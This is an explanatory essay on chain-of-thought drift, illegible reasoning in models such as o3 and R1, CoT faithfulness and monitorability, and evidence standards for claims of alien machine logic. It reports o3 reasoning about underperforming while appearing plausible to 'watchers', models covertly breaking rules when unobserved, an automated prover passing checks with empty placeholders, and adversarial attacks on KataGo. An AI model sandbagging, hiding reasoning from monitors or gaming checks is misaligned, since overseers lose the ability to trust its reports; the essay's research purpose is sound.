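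This proof shows that rewarding answers allows drift, but not that it causes drift. In the experiments, drift arose when a task was new to the model, so training couldn't just draw out an ability it already had. Training runs that started from the same model and used the same problems drifted in different directions.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. They suggest that developers may therefore have to make the most advanced models less capable to keep their reasoning readable. The theorem doesn't quite support this, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. People occasionally get 2 + 2 wrong, so as a model's chance of getting it wrong approaches zero, its drift grows without limit, even if its reasoning is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their proof could be entirely in the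 answers. They reply that if a model draws correct answers from reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, the reasoning's meaning has changed. But a model could also write a correct argument that people can easily read but rarely think of themselves.

There is some practical evidence that making a model's reasoning easier to read can reduce its performance. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. Mixing languages isn't necessarily a sign of alien reasoning, though, since bilingual people do it too.

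### The words o3 used

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of AI models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared in the models' reasoning far more often than in ordinary web text. Some unusual terms had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to be linked to breaking rules. Other terms, including "illusions" and "overshadow", kept changing meaning.

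*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes examples of both kinds. In one, o3 is considering whether to do a task badly on purpose, and writes: "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." Most readers can work out who the watchers are. It is hard to find any meaning in another o3 passage: "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade."

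Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), writing on OpenAI's alignment research blog, tracked o3's use of several words through part of its training by examining saved copies of the model. Early on, the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking its work from outside the task. The researchers found these words only after a lot of reading by hand. A familiar word with a new meaning is easier to miss than a string of gibberish.

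The strings of repeated words may have a different origin. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher who worked on the 2025 study says the strings seem to come almost entirely from later safety training, which adjusted the chain of thought directly. Before that training, the model was already using words with changed meanings, but its text was much less repetitive. If this is right, o3's strangest text is poor evidence of how rewarding a model's answers affects its reasoning, and it would also show that supervised training can make reasoning harder to read. Sullivan and Koller's theorem allows for this, because the limit it sets on drift is finite but can be high.

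Another commenter replies that even o3's earlier text is harder to read than any other model's they have worked with. Later OpenAI models have also written some unusual text. According to the same discussion, Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often made sense in their English sentences.

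### An illegibility study and its rerun

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tried to measure how common illegible reasoning was. In the main test of DeepSeek's R1, he gave the model 100 graduate-level science questions without their multiple-choice options, three times each. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored each chain of thought for meaningless text, with higher scores for less legible reasoning. Average scores were 4.59 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for Qwen's QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models derived from R1.

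Sullivan and Koller report that accuracy fell considerably when Jose removed the illegible parts, which suggests that the models were using them. But when he collected 100 answers to each of 100 questions, he found very little overall relation between the legibility of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer. More legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others.

Both results could be true. Illegible text might help a model that would have done just as well with readable text. The model might also do worse after a deletion simply because it isn't used to continuing from text with pieces missing, a difficulty Jose has acknowledged.

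A bigger problem emerged when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with Jose's code in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. R1's weights are public, so several companies run copies of it, and the rerun used a copy run by a different company.

| | Original host | Second host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | none |
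| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The difference was largest on the questions where the original text had been least legible. The first host's copy got 78% of those wrong, and the second host's got 48% wrong. The first host had probably set the model up badly, so much of the gibberish may have come from that setup rather than from R1's training.

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that GPT-4o had given some high scores to text that was legible but hard to follow. He still finds it interesting that the models seemed to get some use out of the illegible text. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a model as the judge.

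### What strange text could be

Strange text in a model's reasoning could be shorthand, a private code that others could learn to translate, filler that gives the model more time to compute, noise, or a habit left over from training. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the text and letting the model continue from there, or by studying how the model uses the strange words.

| Explanation | Delete the text | Paraphrase it in plain words | Have other models translate it | Check what the words mean |
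| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Translations agree | Stable and close to ordinary use |
| Private code | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls if the paraphrase uses the ordinary meanings | Translations agree after enough examples | Stable but new |
| Filler | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds if the new text is as long | Translations disagree | No stable meaning |
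| Noise | Accuracy holds or rises | Accuracy holds | Translations disagree | No stable meaning |
| Training artefact | Accuracy holds or falls slightly | Accuracy holds | Translations disagree | No stable meaning, but the words appear in predictable places |

**Shorthand.** *The unintelligibility is ours* gives a good example from DeepSeek V3.2. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model starts in fairly complete sentences, then drops verbs and spaces and shortens the names. This shorthand isn't more efficient for the model, even though its developers had penalised long reasoning. "Dog" is one token, while the model's "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 with the words written out. The model also sometimes replaces a Chinese character with one that sounds the same but makes no sense, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically.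 Since the model doesn't type, it is probably imitating people's hurried typed notes.

"Watchers" is closer to a private code, since its meaning was new but fairly stable. Colleagues who share an office often invent a few words like this too, without creating a new language.

Researchers can test a whole text by checking whether another model can use it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models by giving two weaker models the first part of the reasoning and having them finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B gave the most accurate answers, but its reasoning was among the least useful to the weaker models. Kimi K2, however, tied for third in accuracy, and its reasoning was the most useful. Across the 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.35, which could easily be chance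 in so small a sample. Reasoning may also score badly because it leaves out steps rather than because its language is strange.

A text that other models can't use may still mean something to the model that wrote it, particularly if each training run drifts in its own direction. Translation can also make meaningless text look meaningful, because a fluent model asked to translate gibberish will probably read it charitably and produce something sensible. One precaution is to replace the original text with the translation and check whether the original model still reaches the answer. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* compares turning a chain of thought into a single coherent story to reading tea leaves, because the model may be searching among several ideas at once.

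**Filler.** Each extra token gives a model more computation to use, even if the token is only a dot. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which filler improved performance, mostly on problems that a model can split into parts and work on in parallel. METR, which measures AI capabilities, found long runs of dots in GPT-5's reasoning when it evaluated the model. A commenter on 1a3orn's post noticed that nearly every block had exactly 16 dots, so the number probably carried no information. To test whether the dots were filler, researchers could replace each block with 16 other meaningless tokens.

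1a3orn suggests that filler might also help by pushing a repetitive line of thought further back in the text, much as a walk helps a person who is stuck. In one example, o3 repeats a few words more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then writes that it will step back. If this explanation is right, the strange words should come in large blocks, and models that can use tools should write fewer of them because they have other ways to break the pattern.

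Noise and training artefacts produce such similar text that researchers need other evidence to distinguish them. Noise from a faulty set-up should disappear when someone runs the same model properly, as R1's gibberish did, whereas a training artefact should remain and depend on how developers trained the model. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training small versions of R1 on mathematics. Several set-ups, especially those that made the choice of words more random, produced high accuracy alongside nonsensical tokens.

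Artefacts can arise because training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including the parts that didn't help. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. Similarly, according to a Meta report quoted in the comments, gibberish usually declined early in training but could increase later if it happened to appear in successful attempts.

Some people suspect that models use strange words to hide their reasoning. 1a3orn doubts it, partly because a model doing this should use such words more when it has reason to expect that someone is checking its behaviour. But o3 used "marinade" less often on tests of its alignment (6,943 times the rate in ordinary text) than on science questions (8,344 times).

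More than one explanation may apply to the same model. A habit could begin as an artefact and later become useful as filler, so a single test on the finished model might not show how the text got that way.

### Reasoning without words

Hao and colleagues built Coconut, a model that can take reasoning steps without writing any tokens. Its last layer produces a list of activations as usual, but the program feeds the list straight back in as the next input. Hao and colleagues call each list fed back this way a continuous thought.

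Coconut first learned from solutions with every step written out. Later stages of training replaced the first written step with a continuous thought, then the first two, and so on. Training scored only the remaining text, so the continuous thoughts had to help the model predict that text but didn't have to preserve the meaning of the steps they replaced.

The most interesting results came from puzzles about chains of categories. In one such puzzle, every wug is a dax and a fep, each of those belongs to further categories, and the model must work out whether Sam the wug is a tove or a norp. A model that reasons in words has to choose dax or fep and follow it, possibly to a dead end. Hao and colleagues found that a continuous thought could represent several possible next steps at once, and that the model gradually dropped the unpromising ones. Coconut was more accurate on these puzzles than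 a model that wrote out its steps, and it used fewer tokens.

They could partly inspect the model's reasoning by making it switch back to words after a chosen number of continuous thoughts and looking at which steps it then gave a high probability. The results resembled breadth-first search, a standard computing method that explores every option one step ahead before going two steps ahead. So a model can reason without words and still use a method that people know and can describe.

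The published experiments are still on small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and a similar method, CODI, which trains a model to match the activations of a second model that writes out its steps. The largest of the paper's three base models had about four billion parameters. These experiments don't show whether any leading commercial system works this way.

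Ordinary models also do part of their reasoning in activations. Deleting or paraphrasing text can't reveal that part, so researchers have to study the activations directly, for example with the methods that identified the J-space.

### When readable text is misleading

Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it had actually used a different method. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, calls a chain of thought faithful if it explains how the model actually reached its answer. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell writes in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons* (2026) that a chain of thought can improve a model's answers without being faithful.

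*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to show its real reasoning. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Its text may carry information other than its apparent meaning. Or the model may reason in its activations, so that the reasoning no longer appears in the text.

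Some of the tests for strange text are useful here too. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's income is too low. A tester can change the income in the written reasoning and let the model continue. If it still recommends refusal, the stated reason probably didn't decide the outcome. If the recommendation changes, the text influenced it, though other things may have too. A tester can also replace the whole text with a careful paraphrase. If accuracy falls even though the meaning is the same, the original wording mattered.

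In the OpenAI and Apollo study, a model broke rules covertly more often when researchers removed its remarks about being tested from its chain of thought, and less often when they added such remarks. This is good evidence that the remarks affected what the model did. But in other cases, a model worked out the appropriate action in its chain of thought and then did something else.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model's answer. It can still be useful evidence. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone can detect what a model is doing, such as cheating on a task, by reading its reasoning. Text can be monitorable even if it is inelegant or incomplete. A comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cites a comparison in which o3, despite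 its odd vocabulary, was about as monitorable as o4-mini and Kimi K2, though less so than o3-mini. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Such a decline could mean that the text has become harder to interpret or that it contains less of the reasoning.

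## Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough

A system can write text that nobody can read and contain features that nobody can label, and still be doing something ordinary that nobody has worked out yet. The evidence needed to justify a claim about such a system differs for each of the six readings.

### What would justify the claim

Six kinds of evidence matter:

1. The system succeeds on new cases more often than luck would explain.
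2. Its unusual behaviour forms a regular pattern, which survives changes of subject and wording.
3. Changing the supposed concept or rule inside the system changes the output as the claim predicts.
4. People have made a serious effort to translate what the system does into familiar terms, and have failed.
5. The evidence counts against rival explanations, such as a mistake, a misread question or a faulty set-up.
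6. Someone has a positive account of what the system is doing, and it predicts inferences that the system hasn't made yet.

The first requirement is needed because a strange procedure that gives wrong answers is hard to tell from a malfunction. Getting 12 out of 20 yes-or-no cases right is weak evidence that a procedure works, since guessing would do at least that well about one time in four. Guessing would get 17 or more right only about one time in 800, so a score of 17 is much stronger evidence.

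The third needs its own test, even when researchers can read something sensible inside a model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studied models that predict the next move in a game, using probes that read the current board from the activations. If a model used that board to choose its moves, then when it made an illegal move, the board should usually be wrong in a way that would make the move legal. Under one kind of attack, fewer than half of the illegal moves fitted this explanation in 22 of the 24 combinations of training data and training method tested, so the models were probably not using the board that the probes read.

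The fourth requires a serious effort, which takes more than a few hours of failed guesses. Several teams should try, and they should first show that their methods can recover a concept people already know.

Every reading needs evidence against its rivals, but they differ in what else they need.

| Reading | What else it needs | Main rival to exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unexpected result | Success on new cases | A lucky mistake |
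| Scale | Evidence that the many steps affect the answer | A short route to the same answer |
| Unfamiliar method | Success, a causal role for the steps, and an account that predicts them | The textbook procedure |
| Alien concepts | Success, a regular pattern, a causal role and failed translation | A familiar concept that nobody has recognised, or several mixed together |
| Different logic | Success, a regular pattern and an account that predicts new inferences | Mistakes, unusual word meanings or an unstated premise |
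| No reasoning | An account of the causes that has no use for premises or conclusions | A real but unreliable way of reasoning |

Someone who claims that the machine actually uses a different rule, rather than just giving answers that fit one, also has to show that the rule helps produce those answers. The stronger version of the different-logic claim, that no person could state the rules, also requires evidence that attempts to translate them have failed.

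People are most tempted to skip the fifth requirement, because a list of rivals never feels complete. Two cases from the history of computing show what can go wrong when they do.

### Thompson's circuit, 1996

Some chips consist of cells that software can rewire. Engineers normally use the cells as logic gates, which take in 0s and 1s and put out a 0 or a 1. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an attempt to evolve a circuit on such a chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone.

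He used a 100-cell corner of the chip, with 1,800 bits specifying how the cells were connected and what each one did. A program started with 50 random designs. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played both tones, and scored the design by how much the output voltage differed between them. The program then kept the best design unchanged and bred 49 new ones from the higher scorers, with small random changes. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

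The final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other, a task many people had thought impossible. The chip had no clock, and each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones in any obvious way.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of them constant ruined the circuit's performance.

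Suppose an engineer has only the circuit's wiring diagram and reads it as a diagram of logic gates. The circuit succeeds on tones that were not used to evolve it, its behaviour is regular, and changing the right cells disrupts it. Her best attempts to translate it into "and", "or" and "not" all fail. She has the first four kinds of evidence, and could easily conclude that the circuit follows a logic of its own.

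She missed the rival explanation that the gates were, in Thompson's words, "not being used to 'do' logic." A gate is a group of transistors that amplifies a voltage, and designers follow strict rules to make it behave as though only 0 and 1 existed. Evolution followed no such rules, so the circuit it produced used whatever the transistors happened to do. Thompson thought the unconnected cells might be affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Warming the chip with a 60-watt bulb, or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows, shifted the boundary between the tones. A rule of inference shouldn't depend on temperature, which suggests that the circuit wasn't applying one.

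Engineers who later studied the circuit worked out how most of it turned a tiny difference in timing into a steady output. They couldn't identify the physical effect that registered how long each pulse lasted, but nobody needed a new kind of logic to account for the circuit.

The software equivalent of moving the circuit is running the same program somewhere else. Doing this with DeepSeek R1 showed that the worst of the gibberish in its reasoning came from one company's copy of the model.

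### KataGo's defeat, 2022 to 2024

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

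Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but it defeated KataGo by getting the program to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often didn't drop until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

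Before this, KataGo's record fitted two explanations equally well. The obvious one was that KataGo understood better than anyone which groups of stones were safe. The other was that it had excellent judgement about the positions that good players produce, but no general grasp of what makes a group safe. Ordinary games couldn't distinguish the two, because good players hardly ever build such rings.

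KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and later versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers. One of them used a bigger ring and won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024. The team also tested a program trained through nine rounds of attack and defence, and another with a different kind of network. New attackers beat both, again with rings. The team concluded that the programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily.

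So KataGo's concepts did differ from ours, but in this case it lacked one that people have. Its defeat shows that "new cases" must include cases chosen to make the system fail. It doesn't show that KataGo understood nothing about Go, since people also have blind spots and can reason well outside them.

It also shows how a reputation can distort people's judgment. A spectator who remembered AlphaGo's move 37 might have watched KataGo leave its ring undefended and assumed that the program had a deeper plan. Until the last few moves, KataGo's own estimate of its chances would have supported that assumption.

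### How far the evidence should move an estimate

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why some evidence matters much more than other evidence. Let L be the weaker version of the different-logic claim, that a particular system follows a non-classical rule, and suppose someone starts out thinking L is 1% likely.

They then discover that they can't read the system's chain of thought. Suppose that this is 90% likely if L is true. It is also fairly likely if L is false, say 50%, because shorthand, filler and training artefacts can make text unreadable as well. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

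P(L | unreadable) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.50) = 0.009 / 0.504 ≈ 1.8%

Unreadable text nearly doubles the estimate, but 1.8% is still very low.

Suppose testers find a stable deviant pattern in the system's inferences, write down a rule for it, and correctly predict inferences they haven't seen. If the system does have a different logic (L), they might have a 60% chance of managing this. If it doesn't, their chance should be low, say 1%. To see the effect of this evidence, we can imagine 20,000 systems, of which 200 have a different logic and 19,800 don't.

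- Unreadable text: 180 of the 200 and 9,900 of the 19,800.
- Unreadable text and the pattern: 108 of the 180 and 99 of the 9,900.

That leaves 207 systems, and 108 of them have a different logic, which is about 52%.

The answer depends heavily on some of the inputs and hardly at all on others.

| What changes | After the unreadable text | After the pattern as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8% | 52% |
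| The starting estimate is 0.1% | 0.18% | 10% |
| The starting estimate is 10% | 17% | 92% |
| Unreadable text is 90% likely either way | 1% | 38% |
| The pattern is 90% likely if L is true | 1.8% | 62% |
| The pattern is 5% likely if L is false | 1.8% | 18% |
| The pattern is 0.1% likely if L is false | 1.8% | 92% |

Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the result from 52% to 92%, while making the test better at detecting a different logic raises it only to 62%. Testers with limited time should therefore spend most of it ruling out rival explanations, for instance by rewording the questions and checking how the system uses "if".

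The calculation also assumes that the two findings are independent, apart from any connection through L. But a badly configured copy of a model might produce both gibberish and odd answers. If an unreadable system without a different logic had a 10% chance of showing the pattern for this reason, the final estimate would be about 10%. Searching through many possible patterns also makes a chance match more likely. If each of 100 candidate rules has a 1% chance of fitting the data by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fit. A rule found this way is therefore weak evidence until it correctly predicts new answers.

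The starting estimate of 1% is the weakest input. Nobody has confirmed a case of a machine with a different logic, so there is no record for estimating how common such machines are. But people who disagree about the starting estimate can still agree on what would change their minds. After one successful pattern test, someone who started at 0.1% should be at 10%, and someone who started at 10% should be at 92%. Success on a second, independent test of the same quality would bring them to 87% and 99.9%.

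### Can anyone prove the strongest claim?

The stronger claim is that the machine follows rules no person could set out. This is hard to test. The better testers can explain the machine's inferences, the more of its logic people can state, which counts against the claim. But without any explanation, testers can't tell the machine's answers from random errors.

Suppose engineers train a second network to predict an AI's answers, and it gets 95% of new ones right. No person understands the second network either, so its accurate predictions don't help people understand how the AI reasons.

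This would be good evidence that the answers are regular, and it would rule out random error, but it wouldn't show that the answers are conclusions. A network could presumably learn to predict the voltages in Thompson's circuit too. To show that a machine is drawing inferences, someone has to interpret it as Davidson described.

Partial success offers a better solution. Suppose people can follow three quarters of a machine's inferences but have tried and failed to follow the rest. If the conclusions of the inferences they can't follow also keep turning out to be true, it is reasonable to think that those conclusions come from reasoning too. That would support the claim that some of the machine's reasoning is beyond the people who have tried to follow it. It wouldn't show that the remaining rules conflict with ours, because the obstacle might be alien concepts or the scale of the reasoning.

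Nobody could prove that a machine's logic is entirely foreign to humans by describing how it reasons, but they could build a decent case that nobody has yet understood some part of its reasoning.

### Describing a form of thought without using it

A defender of the strongest claim can reply that being able to describe a way of thinking doesn't mean being able to think that way. People might write down everything about a machine's logic that a test requires and still be unable to reason as the machine does.

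*How to Speak an Alien Language* (Richardson, 2026) examines a similar idea about language, the philosopher Matti Eklund's suggestion that reality might have features that only a language with a different structure from ours could present. Eklund accepts that we could describe such features in English, but to present them, our sentences would also have to mirror their structure. For example, "there are no dinosaurs" and "the number of dinosaurs is zero" are true in the same circumstances, but the second makes it sound as if numbers were things, so one of the two may reflect reality better.

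We could try to get around the limits of English by borrowing words. If angels use the word "flurg", we can introduce a word F that refers to whatever they refer to by "flurg". Eklund objects that F wouldn't represent the thing in the way the angels' word does. Richardson answers that we could also stipulate that F has the same logical form as "flurg", or at least preserves whatever makes "flurg" a better representation. He admits that this might be impossible in practice, but sees nothing that rules it out in principle.

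Richardson distinguishes understanding a sentence indirectly, which is knowing what it means, from understanding it directly, which happens when hearing it is enough to make someone think the thought it expresses. He imagines a language that people can understand directly only by forming mental images. A person who never has mental images might learn from a manual what each sentence is about, but the sentences wouldn't produce the images in them. Richardson concludes that we could represent whatever an alien language represents, but might lack the mental abilities to understand it directly.

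Cappelen and Dever show that we may be able to borrow a word for an AI's concept without understanding the concept. We could define "gloobish" as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". We could then say truly that some patients are gloobish, without having any idea what is wrong with them. They compare this to making up an English word that means whatever a certain line of Homer means, when we can't read Greek. To acquire the concept itself, we would need a word that means the same as the machine's, without any mention of the machine in its meaning. They think this is much harder, partly because we don't know what gives the machine's states their meaning.

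The reply therefore depends on how much the description contains.

- A name, like "gloobish", lets people talk about the machine's concept but predicts nothing, so it can't justify any claim about how the machine reasons.
- A rule that predicts the machine's inferences can justify a claim. People who have only the rule know which conclusion comes next, though they may not see why it follows.
- Someone who can think in the machine's way sees why it follows, and for that person the reasoning is intelligible.

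The reply works in the second case. If a rule predicted a machine's inferences but nobody could ever see why its conclusions followed, the reasoning would still be unintelligible, even though people had described it.

But this changes the claim from "no person could set out the machine's rules" to "people can set out the rules but can't see why they work". The new claim is more modest, and testers could collect evidence for it. They would have to check that the rules applied to many subjects, since a rulebook that works only for weather may just contain facts about weather. They would also have to give people a long time to learn, with the kind of teaching and control groups that the hospital needed.

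To find out whether the rule works, they would still have to check its conclusions by ordinary means, such as waiting to see whether it rains. If the conclusions always turn out to be true when the premises are, the rule looks like a valid principle that people had missed rather than a law that conflicts with ours. Frege's view allows for such missed principles.

### The costs of getting it wrong

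How much evidence is enough also depends on what someone will do with the answer. Suppose that acting on a claim costs A if the claim is false, and that failing to act on it costs R if the claim is true. Acting is then worthwhile if

P(claim) > A / (A + R)

The diagnostic system sorts patients by a distinction with no medical name, and the hospital could spend another month studying whether that distinction is new. The month might be a loss of one unit if it isn't, while ignoring a real discovery might be a loss of 50. The hospital should then do the research if the claim that the distinction is new is more than about 2% likely. Letting the system overrule the doctors would require much stronger evidence. If that would lose 50 units when the claim is false, and refusing would lose one when it is true, the hospital should wait until the claim is about 98% likely.

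Being unable to follow a system's reasoning gives people no reason to think the system is right, because a concept can be beyond human understanding and still be wrong for the task. Trust has to rest on something else, such as a proof that other programs can check or a record that includes attempts to make the system fail. The Go program KataGo had a superb record without such attempts, yet it estimated a 99% chance of winning in games it was about to lose.

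Deferring to a system because its reasoning is supposedly beyond human understanding also stops people from finding out whether it is. If a bank tells Lucie that no human could grasp why it refused her mortgage, and she accepts this, nobody will check whether the reason was the late payments or the French films. The system's supplier has an obvious interest in the claim, since it is hard to blame a supplier for a mistake that nobody can understand.

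*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) argues that institutions that rely on systems they can't examine will also gradually lose the people who could have examined them. Park's best example is the small network that added numbers by rotating, which researchers could decode only because they already knew the mathematics and recognised it. If a society stopped training such people because machines were ahead of them, it would understand less and less machine reasoning, even if the machines stayed the same. Park is arguing for public funding of mathematics, and he doesn't measure how often people defer to machines. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would gradually make machine reasoning seem beyond human understanding even if it wasn't.

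He also describes people who didn't defer. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used ideas from a distant part of number theory to disprove a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the argument, simplified it and published an account that others could use. If they had decided that the machine's reasoning was beyond them, they would have been wrong, and the result would have been much less useful. A later attempt to have an automated system write the disproof in Lean went badly because Lean's library lacked some of the necessary mathematics. The system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing, which only someone who knew the subject could notice.

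Wrongly rejecting a claim can also do harm. If a hospital dismisses a real distinction as noise, patients go without a treatment that might have helped them. A safety team that assumes a model uses words in the ordinary way may see "watchers" in its reasoning and miss what the word refers to. Cappelen and Dever raise a more basic version of this problem. An instruction never to injure a human being works as intended only if the system has a concept close enough to our concept of injury. A team that has ruled out alien concepts in advance will see the system repeat the instruction correctly and conclude that it understands the instruction as we do.

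These errors call for different precautions, and a team can take both without deciding whether the claim is true. To prepare for the possibility that the system has concepts people lack, the team can test instructions on unusual cases and look for unexplained patterns inside the model. To avoid giving the system extra authority because of that possibility, the team can require checks that don't depend on anyone following the system's reasoning.
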